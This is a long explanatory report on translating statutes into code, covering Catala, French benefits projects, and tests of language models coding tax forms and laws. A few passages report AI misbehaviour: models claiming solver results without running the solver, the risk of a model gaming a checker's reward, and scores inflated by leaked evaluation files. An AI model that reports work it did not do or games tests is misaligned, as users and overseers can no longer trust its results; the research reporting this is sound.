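A House staffer who asks a chatbot for a bill may give it little more than a policy idea. A government planning a rewrite could give a current model the drafting office's manual and the whole code, with definitions and cross-references attached to each section. The model could produce a derivation table as it worked, while ordinary software checked that every citation led to a real provision and a second model searched for distinguishing cases.

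The reading tests suggest that accuracy depends partly on what a tool is given to read and how much it is asked at once. Hariri and Ho's models gained about 12 points of accuracy from seeing the relevant law. Westlaw's tool limited questions to 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the explanation of what each question meant. When they asked Lexis's tool 24 questions about three states at a time instead of all the states at once, half of its answers changed and its accuracy rose from 66 to 83 per cent.

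The House already has a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change the text of the US Code and returns an error if it can't place a change with confidence. A chatbot might instead cite a section that doesn't exist. Software like the Comparative Print Suite can confirm that an amendment fits the text it amends, but it can't detect when a drafter wrote "credit" instead of "deduction" by mistake.

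The bad drafts in Congress are therefore weak evidence that a well-equipped system would draft badly. There is no direct evidence that it would draft well either, because nobody appears to have published a test in which a 2026 model rewrote a substantial part of a code with this kind of support.

### The comparison nobody has run

No one seems to have run the most useful experiment, a blind comparison of AI and human nonsubstantive rewrites. Researchers would give the same old statute to a model and to a team of professional drafters, hide who wrote which version, and ask lawyers to find cases that would come out differently under the original and each rewrite. The two rewrites would need to be about equally short and clear, since a cautious writer can avoid most errors by copying the original.

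A US Code title that Congress has not yet restated would be a fairer test than New Zealand's income tax law. The New Zealand law would be convenient because officials have already recorded many of the human drafters' mistakes, but those records are public, so a model may have seen the corrections during its training. The lawyers would need months, and ideally a payment for each difference they confirmed, since many of New Zealand's errors came to light only after years of use. It would also help to ask them for a set of facts and the outcome under each version, instead of a rating out of ten. The law students in Quebec could barely agree on ratings, whereas other lawyers can check a specific case.

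## What did people learn by turning statutes into code by hand?

Lawyers can check a specific case under an old text and a new one, but checking thousands takes a computer and a coded version of both texts. People have translated statutes into code by hand for about 40 years, mostly to calculate taxes and benefits and seldom to compare drafts. Their experience still matters for rewriting because they had to turn every unclear phrase into a condition, a number or a question for the user.

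### From British nationality to Catala

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues turned the British Nationality Act, which sets out who qualifies for British nationality, into a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes rules and the computer works out what follows from them. This suits a statute full of "if" and "and", but the Act's rule on abandoned babies caused trouble. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents turn up and neither qualifies, the conclusion no longer holds. Ordinary logic doesn't allow a new fact to cancel a proven conclusion. Sergot and colleagues recognised that the Act required reasoning that does, which logicians call "nonmonotonic".

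In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) found the same pattern in tax and benefits law and built a programming language, also named Catala, around it. They designed it for laws that are "algorithms in disguise", such as an income tax or a family benefit, where a set of facts determines an amount of money.

They took the logic from Sarah Lawsky, an American professor of tax law. Statutes usually begin with a general rule and add exceptions later, sometimes pages later. Programmers tend to test for the special cases first and leave the general case until last. Lawsky argued that a version of default logic fits statutes best. A default has three parts, a, b and c. If a holds, and b is consistent with everything known, then c can be concluded. Her preferred version also ranks the defaults, so that an exception overrides the rule it modifies.

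In Catala, the coder gives each quantity a base case and any number of exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues write this as

⟨ e₁, …, eₙ | j :– c ⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition for the base case and c is its value. Each exception has a condition of its own, and can have further exceptions.

| Exceptions that apply | Base condition j | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | Makes no difference | The exception's value |
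| None | True | The base value c |
| None | False | No value |
| Two or more of equal rank | Makes no difference | The program stops with an error |

When exceptions in a statute conflict, lawyers can argue about which is more specific, but a Catala coder has to rank them in advance, or the program will halt at the first case that triggers both. Merigoux and colleagues treat such a halt as a sign of a coding mistake or a serious flaw in the law.

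Catala coders also copy each paragraph of the law into the file and write the code for it directly underneath. This shows which provision each piece of code comes from, much as a derivation table does for a rewritten statute. France's income tax software, which runs to about 80,000 lines in a language that only the tax authority uses, shows why this helps. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, quotes one expression from the published version. Only the person who wrote that expression could know which article of law it represents.

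The other habit is pair programming, in which a lawyer explains the provision while a programmer writes the code. In French agencies, lawyers usually write a long specification in ordinary prose, and programmers work from it, often without looking at the statute again. Programmers and lawyers at one agency told Merigoux and colleagues that the specification was often ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone asking what it meant. Presumably many interpretations of the law were decided in those calls.

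### A house sale, step by step

Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the profit from their taxable income. A lawyer working on Catala considered it one of the hardest sections in the code. Suppose Ana has owned a house for six years and has lived in it with her husband Ben for the last three. They sell it for a $400,000 profit and file a joint tax return.

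Subsection (a) excludes the gain if the taxpayer owned the home and used it as a principal residence for periods adding up to at least two years during the five years before the sale. The coder turns this into two lists of dates, one for ownership and one for use, and requires at least 730 days from each. Ana passes both tests, so under subsection (a) alone, the whole $400,000 would be free of tax.

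Paragraph (b)(1) then limits the exclusion to $250,000, so the coder has to relabel the earlier result as "uncapped" and define the final exclusion as the smaller of that amount and the cap. Now $150,000 of the gain is taxable.

Paragraph (b)(2)(A) changes the cap itself, by "substituting" $500,000 for $250,000 on some joint returns. Either spouse must meet the ownership test, both must meet the use test, and paragraph (3) must not bar either of them. That paragraph comes later in the text and denies the exclusion to anyone who has already used it for another sale in the previous two years. If A stands for "paragraph (A) applies", the cap becomes

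⟨ ⟨ | A :– $500,000 ⟩ | true :– $250,000 ⟩

The $250,000 cap is the base case, which always holds, and the $500,000 cap is an exception to it. Ana and Ben satisfy A, so they owe no tax on the gain. If the coder forgot to mark the second cap as an exception, the computer would find two valid caps and stop.

If Ben had moved in only a year before the sale, paragraph (A) would fail and paragraph (B) would apply. Paragraph (B) adds together the limits each spouse would have had if they had never married. Ana would have $250,000 and Ben nothing, so $150,000 would be taxable again. The program gets this result by running the single-person calculation once for each spouse. Paragraph (B) also treats each spouse as owning the house whenever either of them did. Coding that rule requires merging two lists of dates, which the 2021 version of Catala couldn't do, so the published code's entry for that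 step is a placeholder that returns an empty list.

### Where the coder has to choose

The calculation above depends on several interpretive choices about subsection (a). One is whether the two years of ownership and the two years of use must be the same two years. A tenant might rent a house for two years, buy it, move out at once and sell it two years later. The statute doesn't directly address this case. The coder kept separate lists of dates for ownership and use, so the tenant gets the exclusion. This is correct because a Treasury regulation allows the two periods to fall at different times.

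Merigoux and colleagues took the same regulation, section 1.121-1(c)(1), to mean that a year is always 365 days, and they left years out of Catala as a unit of duration. They present this as making the law clearer, but the regulation accepts either 730 days or 24 full months, and the two can differ. Suppose a woman lives in her house from the start of February 2021 to the end of June 2022, lets it to tenants, moves back in from the start of February to the end of August 2025, and sells it on 1 September. That is 24 full months but only 727 days, so she qualifies for the exclusion under the regulation but not under the code.

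A careful team that included tax lawyers missed this distinguishing case, which probably affects very few people. Still, the code is easy to check on this point because "730 day" appears right under the paragraph it represents.

Coders can also avoid a choice by leaving it to the user. The program asks for the dates on which a house was someone's principal residence, but doesn't work out whether it was. Someone who divides his time between a city flat and a lake house has to decide which is his principal residence before he can enter anything, and that may be the only question on which he needs a lawyer.

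### What the proofs cover

Merigoux and colleagues used F*, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the central step of the compiler that translates Catala into ordinary programming languages. They proved that the translated code gives the same result as the rules for base cases and exceptions. The proof took one person about a month and ran to 3,500 lines. Their first version of the theorem was false and they had to prove a different one, which suggests that even this narrow step was worth checking.

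The proof leaves out some features of the language and covers a separate model of the translation, about 100 lines long, which the researchers compared with the real compiler by eye. The developers call it a "partial certification" in the software's documentation, OCaml's *Catala*.

None of this shows whether the coder read the law correctly. If the coder writes 730 days, the proof helps to ensure that the computer will apply 730 days, and the woman with 24 full months still loses. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, explicitly leaves the reading to the programmer, who has to make sure that the program captures "the letter and intent of the law".

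Lawyers check that part, but it isn't clear how well they can do it from the code. Merigoux and colleagues showed 15 French law students the code for subsection (a). Most responses were positive, but the students were divided on whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said and nothing more. The researchers attributed this division to the students' unfamiliarity with American tax law. The doubters may have been right, though, since the code contained the 730-day rule.

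In Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Merigoux said the whole method achieves up to 99 per cent fidelity but is not infallible. He didn't explain what the other 1 per cent is a share of. It could be provisions, cases or money, and how serious the errors are would depend heavily on which.

### A missing exception in French family benefits

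The team's first full-size test was calculating French family benefits, which depend on the number of dependent children and the household's income and location. The rules take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The Catala version has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, and contains 83 definitions and rules.

The researchers ran some test cases through their program and the government's online simulator, and found no differences. The simulator had no option for a child in the care of social services, so for that case they read its source code, which is public as part of the OpenFisca project.

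The researchers found an error in the simulator that they hadn't been looking for. Article L755-12 exempts single-child families in France's overseas territories from the income cap on family benefits, but the simulator applied the cap to them. OpenFisca corrected the code after the researchers reported the error.

The researchers found this small error because they had gone through the articles one at a time and written code for each exception. The test cases had all passed, because nobody had thought to try a well-off family with one child in, say, Martinique.

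### Rebuilding the housing benefits system

Housing benefits were harder to turn into code. They cost about €18 billion a year and go to more than 5.5 million recipients. France created three benefits between 1945 and 1977 and has reformed them repeatedly since, leaving six calculation methods and four formulas. The national family benefits fund (CNAF) calculates most payments with a system called CRISTAL, which dates from about 1997. *Experience report* (Merigoux, 2023) points out that few researchers had tried to replicate a program that a public administration already used.

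In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) wanted to compare the fund's code with the law, but they couldn't use the code. CNAF had published its older program, CRISTAL, in a form that nobody outside the fund could read. A newer program, from about 2018, was secret and used a proprietary language. So the researchers wrote their own version from the law.

| Part of the project | Amount |
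|---|---|
| Statutes and regulations collected | 106 pages |
| Code written | 7,000 lines |
| Law and code printed together | 285 pages |
| Lawyer and programmer working as a pair | 50 hours |
| Legal research and other programming | 120 hours |

They estimated the total at one and a half to two months of one person's work. If two people each worked the 50 hours, each page of law took roughly two hours of combined labour.

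The team reported the kinds of disagreement it found with the existing system, but not how often they occurred. Several were in the forms claimants fill in. The fund asked for a baby's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it made the calculation easier. It also described claimants' family situations in simplified terms that could confuse people. In one borderline case, where two of the benefits meet, the existing system favoured the claimant, possibly without anyone noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, the main paper on the project, calls such decisions "unnoticed micro-choices".

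Other mistakes were in the law. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 when it should have been €59.47, and another lacked a table of figures that the calculation needed. The researchers reported both, and the government corrected them in an order of 29 July 2022. A reader might have overlooked the missing table, but the researchers needed it to finish the program.

### Who settles the doubtful points?

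Liane Huttner, a legal scholar who led the Catala project with Merigoux, told Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne that nothing goes into the code without the approval of the lawyer in the pair. If the text is unclear, the team adds a note on the difficulty and leaves the choice to whoever uses the program. If a word such as "child" has different definitions in two parts of a law, they create a variable for each. Huttner described the team as "merely mouths for the law" and said they claimed no authority to interpret it.

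That is modest but not quite accurate. Coders can only flag a choice they recognise as one, and nobody flagged the 365-day year as a doubtful reading, because the team thought the regulation had settled it.

CNAF, which runs the existing software, has more influence than an outsider would expect. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed ten officials in the government departments responsible for housing, the budget and social security, and learned that engineers, not lawyers, write the housing ministry's detailed rules on the calculation. If CNAF reports that it can't program a rule, the ministry rewrites it. The departments meant to supervise CNAF can't see its code and lack the expertise to inspect it, and CNAF chooses the targets they set for it. The researchers gave the officials a simulator that explains each step of the calculation, hoping to make their relationship with CNAF less one-sided.

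Even an estimate on a website can look like an official reading of the law, and French ministries have fought over who may calculate benefits. According to Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code*, a contentious arbitration gave the Ministry of Solidarity and Health sole responsibility for these calculations. The government then merged an earlier benefits simulator, Mes Aides, into its official one in 2020.

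COHUBICOL's *Catala*, a review by a European research project on law and computing, warns against treating a Catala program as an authoritative statement of the law, because the coders usually have no legal power to decide what a rule means. It also objects to the developers' stated aim of "semantic equivalence with the law", because a statute's meaning depends partly on court decisions and fundamental rights, which change. The developers do tell users to gather earlier cases along with the statutes before they start, but someone has to keep that collection up to date as courts decide new cases.

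It is unclear how widely French agencies use Catala for live payments. In the documentation for version 1.1.0, its developers still describe it as a research project with an unstable compiler. Inria (2025) lists Apollo, a programme for software that supports public policy, among those it runs for the state. That description would fit Catala, but a research programme is not yet a working system for paying housing benefits.

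### Do separate coders agree?

People who code the same statute separately can write different rules because they interpret it differently. In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) tested over two weeks how similarly legally trained coders would code parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The coders' rules were significantly more alike when they first agreed on "atoms", the basic legal terms from which they would build the rules, but differences remained. According to the magazine Research Features, the three participants read some provisions differently and so produced different code, partly because of ambiguous sentences and partly because of complicated links between sections.

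Three people are too few for a reliable rate of agreement. Similarity between the rules is also the wrong measure for a legislature, because two coders can write very different rules that give the same outcome in every case, or almost identical rules that give different outcomes because of one "and".

An older experiment, reported in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), did compare outcomes. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that enforced speed limits, then ran every program on data from the same hour-long commute. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A speed limit is about as precise as a law can be, but the programmers still had to decide whether a driver who speeds for five minutes has committed one offence or hundreds, and whether to ignore speeds slightly over the limit. They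 had no legal training, and a lawyer working with them would probably have ruled out the extremes.

Coders used to assume that they could translate law almost literally. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded the same Australian statute on product intervention orders as Godfrey's students, report that researchers now question this assumption and are trying other methods of interpretation. In Catala, each paragraph of law sits above its code, which shows where the code came from but can make the translation look more literal than it is. A different coder could have written different code for the same paragraph.

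### What this means for a rewrite

A drafter could translate a statute into code to find problems before rewriting it. Whenever the coder has to choose how to interpret a phrase, the question should go to the people responsible for the law. They might answer it in the new text and declare the change, as British drafters did, or decide to leave the phrase alone.

Turning the code back into prose and enacting it would be riskier. Code fixes one reading for everyone whose case goes through it, so the new statute would have outcome equivalence under the coder's reading but could lose every other reading a lawyer might have defended. If Congress replaced section 121 and its regulation with a clean text based on the Catala version, a seller would need 730 days, and the rule about 24 full months would be gone. The new text would be shorter and clear, so under *Bowen* and *Fleming* a court would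 probably enforce it.

The amount of labor required limits both uses. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15 per cent of section 121, although they expected the rest to be easier. They think a small team could formalize the whole US tax code in a few years. At the housing project's pace, and assuming 500 words to a page, one person would need about 80 years to encode the 33 million words of the US Code. A government could afford that, but much of the Code doesn't calculate anything, and Huttner thinks coders should generally not encode such law. The government would also have to pay for more coding whenever Congress amended a section, which is one reason researchers have begun to ask language models to write the Catala code.

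## How well can AI turn statutes into code?

Current language models can turn tax forms into programs that get nearly every tax return right. Models have done much worse on other kinds of law, but most of those tests used older ones. The scores are hard to compare because each measures agreement with a different answer key, and some of the keys have little to do with the outcome of a case.

### From tax forms to programs

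The best results come from a system called Law&Order. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, used it to translate 26 federal and state tax forms, with their official instructions, into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a programming language that mathematicians also use to check proofs. Tax forms suit this work because they already consist of small boxes, or cells. The taxpayer fills in some of them, and the instructions explain how to calculate the others. The system works through the calculated cells like this:

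1. Ordinary software finds every cell on the form and creates an empty function, a small piece of program, for each one that needs a calculation.
2. A language model reads the form and its instructions and fills in the functions.
3. The system runs the program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package. People wrote these returns, which give the correct value of every cell.
4. If a cell comes out wrong, the model rewrites that cell's function. The system then runs everything again, for up to 20 rounds.
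5. The researchers freeze the program and test it on returns that accountants wrote separately and that the system has never seen.

One cell in the 2025 program limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For most people the limit is $40,000. It falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 who paid $30,000 in these taxes can therefore deduct $25,000. If the model left out the reduction, the cell would show $30,000, and a sample return with these figures would reveal the mistake. Checking only the final tax bill would show that there was an error, but not which cell caused it.

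Han and colleagues report 66 per cent accuracy for the best model alone and 100 per cent for Law&Order on 51 unseen returns. The 66 per cent comes from GPT-6 filling in 2025 returns directly, with web search but without writing a program. When GPT-6 wrote a program in one pass, with no repairs, it got 95 per cent of the 2025 returns right, so most of the gain came from writing a program at all. (The comparison is rough, because the percentages seem to come from 50 returns in one case and 40 in the other.)

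The table shows the share of returns with every cell correct. In general debugging, the model receives details of how its program failed and can revise the program in any way.

| Model and tax year | One pass | General debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, 2025 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, 2025 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2025 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-6, 2024 | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
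| GPT-5.5, 2024 | 29.4% | 72.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2024 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 92.2% |

Cell-by-cell repair greatly improved GPT-5.5's 2025 program but barely improved its 2024 program, which miscalculated the refund line and so got every return with a refund wrong. GPT-6's programs hardly needed the repairs, and general debugging made its perfect 2024 program worse.

### The limits of an answer key

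Law&Order can repair a cell only if a person has already worked out the correct value for at least one taxpayer. OpenTaxSolver supplied at most two sample returns per form. For 2024 these covered about 95 per cent of the cells but only 44 per cent of the branches, the paths a program can take at each "if". The 51 test returns covered 73 per cent of the branches, so a program could contain mistakes in the other 27 per cent and still score 100 per cent on those returns.

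The reference code can also be wrong. For 50 randomly chosen cells, the researchers had an AI tool either prove that Claude Opus 5.5's code always agrees with the reference code or find a case where it doesn't. The two agreed for 43 cells, and six of the seven differences were the model's mistakes. One of these was a missing colon in the label for a spouse's date of birth, which would deny some couples in Virginia an age exemption. In the seventh case, the reference code gave widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000. If a sample return had contained that error, the repair loop would have kept rewriting correct code until it reproduced the error.

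Law&Order also starts from forms, not statutes. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service had already decided what the tax code required in ordinary cases and written the result as steps for the public. Han and colleagues chose forms partly because forms need much less legal interpretation. Their experiment shows that a model can carry out an official reading of the law almost perfectly, but it doesn't test whether the model would have reached that reading from the statute.

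### Data-breach laws in Python

In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to turn statutes into Python, a common programming language. The statutes came from 13 American states and covered when a company must tell people about a breach of their personal data. GPT-4o translated them one paragraph at a time, and the code passed 89.4 per cent of the tests.

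These tests can't show whether the program applies the law correctly, because it describes the law without deciding cases. Maryland's statute, for example, lets a company delay its notice if a law enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede a criminal investigation. The code labels this rule as a permission and stores the condition as text, so a user can't enter the facts of a breach and find out whether the company may wait. One test checks that the code runs, five check its structure, and the other 16 check whether the labels and text match a version that Singhal wrote by hand.

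GPT-4o passed every test on its first attempt for only 40 per cent of paragraphs and within three attempts for 62 per cent, but a user without the answer key couldn't tell which attempt to keep. The matching was strict, so a lawyer might have accepted some of the paragraphs that failed.

The model also handled exemptions worse than the average suggests. Its code passed 86 per cent of the tests on them, but apparently because most paragraphs contain no exemption and the model passes by leaving that field empty. Only 37.5 per cent of the exemptions the model reported matched the key. It also did poorly at recording how rules relate to one another, such as which rule is an exception to which. A legislature could not accept a rewrite with these errors, since a lost exemption puts a duty on people whom the old law had exempted.

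### Code that looks right

The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit, for example for a wind turbine. The site uses decision models, which work like flowcharts and turn the answers to a few questions into a legal result. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 write its own versions of 95 of these models from the legal text, with five attempts at each. Graus could compare 58 of them with the official versions, using 13,080 combinations of answers. For this test, GPT-5.1 was given the questions and possible results, so it only had to work out the rules connecting them.

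On average, the generated models gave the official result in 51 to 53 per cent of cases, but performance varied widely between attempts. The best of five attempts matched the official version in every case for a third of the 58 models, and in at least 90 per cent of cases for half of them. The average may understate what GPT-5.1 could do, because Graus turned off its step-by-step reasoning and gave rare combinations of answers as much weight as common ones.

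Graus also compared the shapes of the flowcharts and found that similar shapes did not guarantee similar results. One generated model, about the noise information that a wind turbine's operator must submit, looked much like the original but agreed with it in only 30 per cent of cases. Another, about permits for alarm systems, had two decision steps instead of nine and agreed with the original in every case. GPT-5.1 had dropped two questions whose answers made no difference. Governments hope a rewrite will produce simpler rules with outcome equivalence, and this is a small example. Graus could confirm the equivalence only by running both versions on every combination of answers.

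Researchers have mostly not run the Catala code that models write, so the published scores are hard to interpret. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) uses 591 provisions, mostly from French tax and benefits law, that people had already coded in Catala, and tests models on 89 of them. GPT-4.1, which had probably never seen Catala before, wrote valid code 2 per cent of the time without examples and 89 per cent with 16 examples. Two smaller models reached 93 per cent after fine-tuning.

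"Valid" means only that the code follows Catala's grammar. The other scores measure how closely it resembles the human version, so one model lost points for writing "on or before 30 April" where the human coders had "before 1 May". Some errors were more serious. One model left out an "except" clause, and models invented several dates. In one case a housing benefit rule ran to the end of December 2023 instead of the end of September. The invented dates were partly due to the test's design, because some provisions didn't contain the dates, which the human coders had presumably found elsewhere. Lorenzo and colleagues don't recommend using such code as it is, but they think it could save time for a lawyer and a programmer working as a pair.

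Code can also run and look plausible while imposing the wrong duty. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) reports an early trial in which GPT-4 translated four legal statements. Three of the translations ran but encoded the wrong rule, and two of those put the obligation on the wrong people.

### The λ_law proposal

When a law has no worked examples, a model translating it into code needs another source of feedback. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose an automatic checker. Their language, λ_law, would extend Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and more precise rules for dates. A language model would translate the law into λ_law, and a small separate program, the kernel, would accept or reject the result. Models could then learn by trial and error, earning a reward for code that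 passes.

Catala's way of handling exceptions already produces three kinds of result, and the proposal gives each a legal meaning.

| Result | What happened in the program | Proposed legal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A value | One rule determined the answer | A settled conclusion |
| A conflict | Two or more exceptions applied at once | An ambiguity that needs human judgement |
| Empty | No rule applied | A gap in the law |

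The simplest example in the proposal is the German law on deadlines. Suppose a one-month period begins with a letter that arrives on 31 January 2026. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the 28th. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. The program returns the deadline, and the kernel would prove that no deadline can fall before the letter arrives or before the unadjusted date.

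A program that omitted the weekend rule would pass both of those checks. Heydari and Leowald accept that a program "might encode the wrong rule", and propose finding such errors with test cases from legal commentaries. But those test cases are another answer key that somebody has to write. They also argue that a model can't game a reward from such a checker. The checker would catch a faulty deduction, but the model could still learn to write rules that pass every test and misstate the law in cases nobody tested.

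The three results are also less informative than they appear in the table. A conflict appears only if the coder has written two competing rules, so a coder who reads "vehicle" as "motor vehicle" without noticing the other reading will get a value for a bicycle instead of a conflict. An empty result could mean that the law has a gap or that the coder missed a section.

For questions of judgement, the kernel would check only the form of the argument. In another of the proposal's examples, five factors help to decide whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The kernel would confirm that the model had addressed all five in the right order, but the model would decide which way each factor pointed.

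Much of the proposal has not been built, although Catala and the logic software and training method it would borrow already exist. Heydari and Leowald present worked examples but no test results, and they acknowledge that they haven't compared their design with other legal AI. They treat GPT-4.1's 89 per cent score on French law as evidence that the translation step is feasible, but that score measures grammar.

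### Why mathematics is further ahead

Heydari and Leowald took their idea from mathematics, where models already work with automatic checkers. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. By comparison, the Internal Revenue Service spent more than two years and $16 million building Direct File, its own tax-filing software. If agents can formalize that much difficult mathematics in under a month, length is no longer the main obstacle to formalizing a legal code.

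Law is harder to turn into code than mathematics because people have to check more of the result. A mathematician relying on a computer-checked theorem has to read its statement and the definitions behind it to make sure they mean what they should, but the software checks the proof, however long it is. In a coded statute, nearly every line is a definition or a rule that someone has to compare with the law, so people have more to check when the statute is longer.

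Legal texts also leave out premises that readers supply without noticing. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied confidentiality agreements, one of which covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most lawyers would assume that this includes spoken information, but that follows logically only if we add the premise that speech is a form of disclosure. The researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, and in 71 a conclusion that the original labels had accepted no longer followed from the contract. Anyone who formalizes such a text has to add the missing premises.

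A model may fill gaps in its translation without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues asked five models to translate contract clauses into logic and then report what a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, concluded from the translation. All five sometimes reported a conclusion without running the solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reported answers were right 83 per cent of the time, but when the researchers ran the solver on its translations, the results were right only 74.5 per cent of the time. The model seems to have supplied what its translations lacked when it reported its answers. That helps someone who wants a quick answer, but a program that has to run without the model would still have the gaps.

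Different models also formalize the same law differently, as human coders do. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine leading models to formalize ten provisions of EU law, including the ban on certain uses of AI. The models' versions gave opposite answers on whether the ban covers police systems that use biometric data to categorise people by race, a point that legal commentators also dispute. Unlike opposite answers from two formal versions of a theorem, these may not mean that either answer is a mistake.

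### Scoring code against real records

If experts disagree about a provision, a program can score well just by matching the interpretation of whoever wrote the answer key. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) replaced the answer key with records of what companies had done. South Korea gives small and medium-sized firms advantages in tax, finance and public contracts, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements over a nine-year period and compared them with coded versions of the law.

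Bae's own hand-coded version agreed with 89 per cent of them. When the size limits changed in 2015, an easily overlooked note at the end of the government's decree let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Including this note raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from between 83 and 86 per cent to about 90 per cent. The note is still printed in the decree and, like Michigan's expired benefit formula, could matter in an old dispute.

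One sentence in the same note can be read two ways. The law normally gives a firm that outgrows the limits three more years of small-firm status. The sentence denies this grace period to firms that the note protects, but doesn't specify whether they can have it once the protection ends. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation, and coded the stricter reading, under which these firms never get the grace period. The companies' statements matched that reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the choice mattered, and the more generous reading in the other 59. This is useful evidence of how companies understood the rule, but it can't settle what the rule means, because many of them may have made the same mistake.

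Bae also had four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, write versions of the rule. Giving them the right provisions improved their scores more when Bae graded them against the hand-coded version than against the companies' records. Part of this difference comes from how Bae set up the test, but it still suggests that scoring a model against one expert's reading can make the model look better than it is. Leaks can also inflate scores. Bae discarded a first round of results after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of its 78 logs. In that round, a model with no access to the law named the correct revenue limit every time. After Bae isolated it from the files, it did so in only 60 per cent of the same cases.

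All these tests work best for law that calculates an amount or puts people into categories. For a provision that calls for judgement, there may be no right answer to check a translation against. In Maryland, a company that has delayed its notice of a data breach must send it "as soon as reasonably practicable" after law enforcement stops objecting. In Singhal and Breaux's test, the correct translation copies this phrase into a text field. That is probably the best way to handle it, but a company that has already waited nine days can't use the program to find out whether that is too long.

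## How can anyone check that the new text does what the old one did?

Many provisions give a definite answer for any set of facts, unlike those that leave a judgment such as whether nine days is too long to wait. A reader can test the definite ones by applying the old and new texts to the same person. Suppose an old statute grants a benefit to anyone whose yearly income is "not more than 20,000", and a model told to use plainer words writes "less than 20,000". The result changes only for someone who earns exactly 20,000, who qualifies under the old text but not under the new one. Methods for finding this error range from careful reading to mathematical proof, and the stronger ones need someone to turn both texts into code first.

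### Reading the texts side by side

Lawyers who compare the two texts can notice things that no program would, such as a word whose meaning depends on old court decisions. They are worse at working out the effect of a small change in wording. A derivation table would match the two benefit sections perfectly, and a reader tired after hundreds of pages might mistake the two phrases for synonyms.

No one seems to have measured how often lawyers miss such changes in statutes. The nearest evidence comes from computing, where administrators write access-control policies, which are rules for who may open which files in a cloud system. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study in which people reviewed changes to such policies. Their accuracy on the hardest part of the task was 39 per cent, and it rose to 93 per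 cent when they had a tool that calculates which requests a policy allows and describes them in plain language. A language model simplifies the description, but the tool discards the simplified version if it differs too much from the exact result.

These policies are written in a strict computer notation, so ambiguity can't explain the poor scores. The reviewers struggled to work out what a change in the text would do, and did much better once they could see its effects. Statutes are longer and vaguer, and lawyers are better trained to read them, so the percentages won't be the same for legal codes. Showing reviewers the changed outcomes as well as the changed words would probably still help.

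### Replaying decided cases

An agency can also apply the new text to the facts of its past decisions and look for different results. This helps because the answers already exist and the people are real. Salaries are often round numbers, so a few thousand benefit files could easily include someone who earns exactly 20,000.

The files also contain officials' mistakes, so some differences will be errors in the old decisions. More seriously, people who knew the old rule excluded them mostly never applied, so if the drafter had made the opposite mistake and widened the rule, the files would contain few of the people who now qualify. Privacy law may keep the files from outside researchers. Past cases also can't include situations that haven't arisen yet. Han and colleagues, whose tax programs matched all 51 unseen returns, acknowledge that agreement on a finite set of examples doesn't establish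 agreement for every taxpayer.

### Inventing new cases

Once a programmer has coded both texts, a computer can invent cases, run both versions on each and report any difference. Suppose it draws incomes at random from the whole numbers from 0 to 40,000. Only one of these 40,001 incomes reveals the error, so the chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/40,001)^10,000 ≈ 0.78.

10,000 random tests have a 78 per cent chance of missing the discrepancy. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 120,000 tests, three times the number of possible incomes, because random draws repeat some incomes. Testing each income once would take only 40,001 tests and would be certain to find the discrepancy. But if the rule also depended on savings, measured on the same scale, there would be 1.6 billion combinations to test.

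A tester who has read the rule can do much better. Mistakes about a limit show up at the limit, so programmers usually test that number and its neighbours. Here they would test 19,999, 20,000 and 20,001, and the test at 20,000 would reveal the error.

Tests can run all the code for the benefit rule and still miss the difference between its two versions. Incomes of 10,000 and 30,000 produce both possible outcomes under each version, but the two versions give the same result for each income. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is therefore no help with this rule, although programmers often use it to judge a set of tests.

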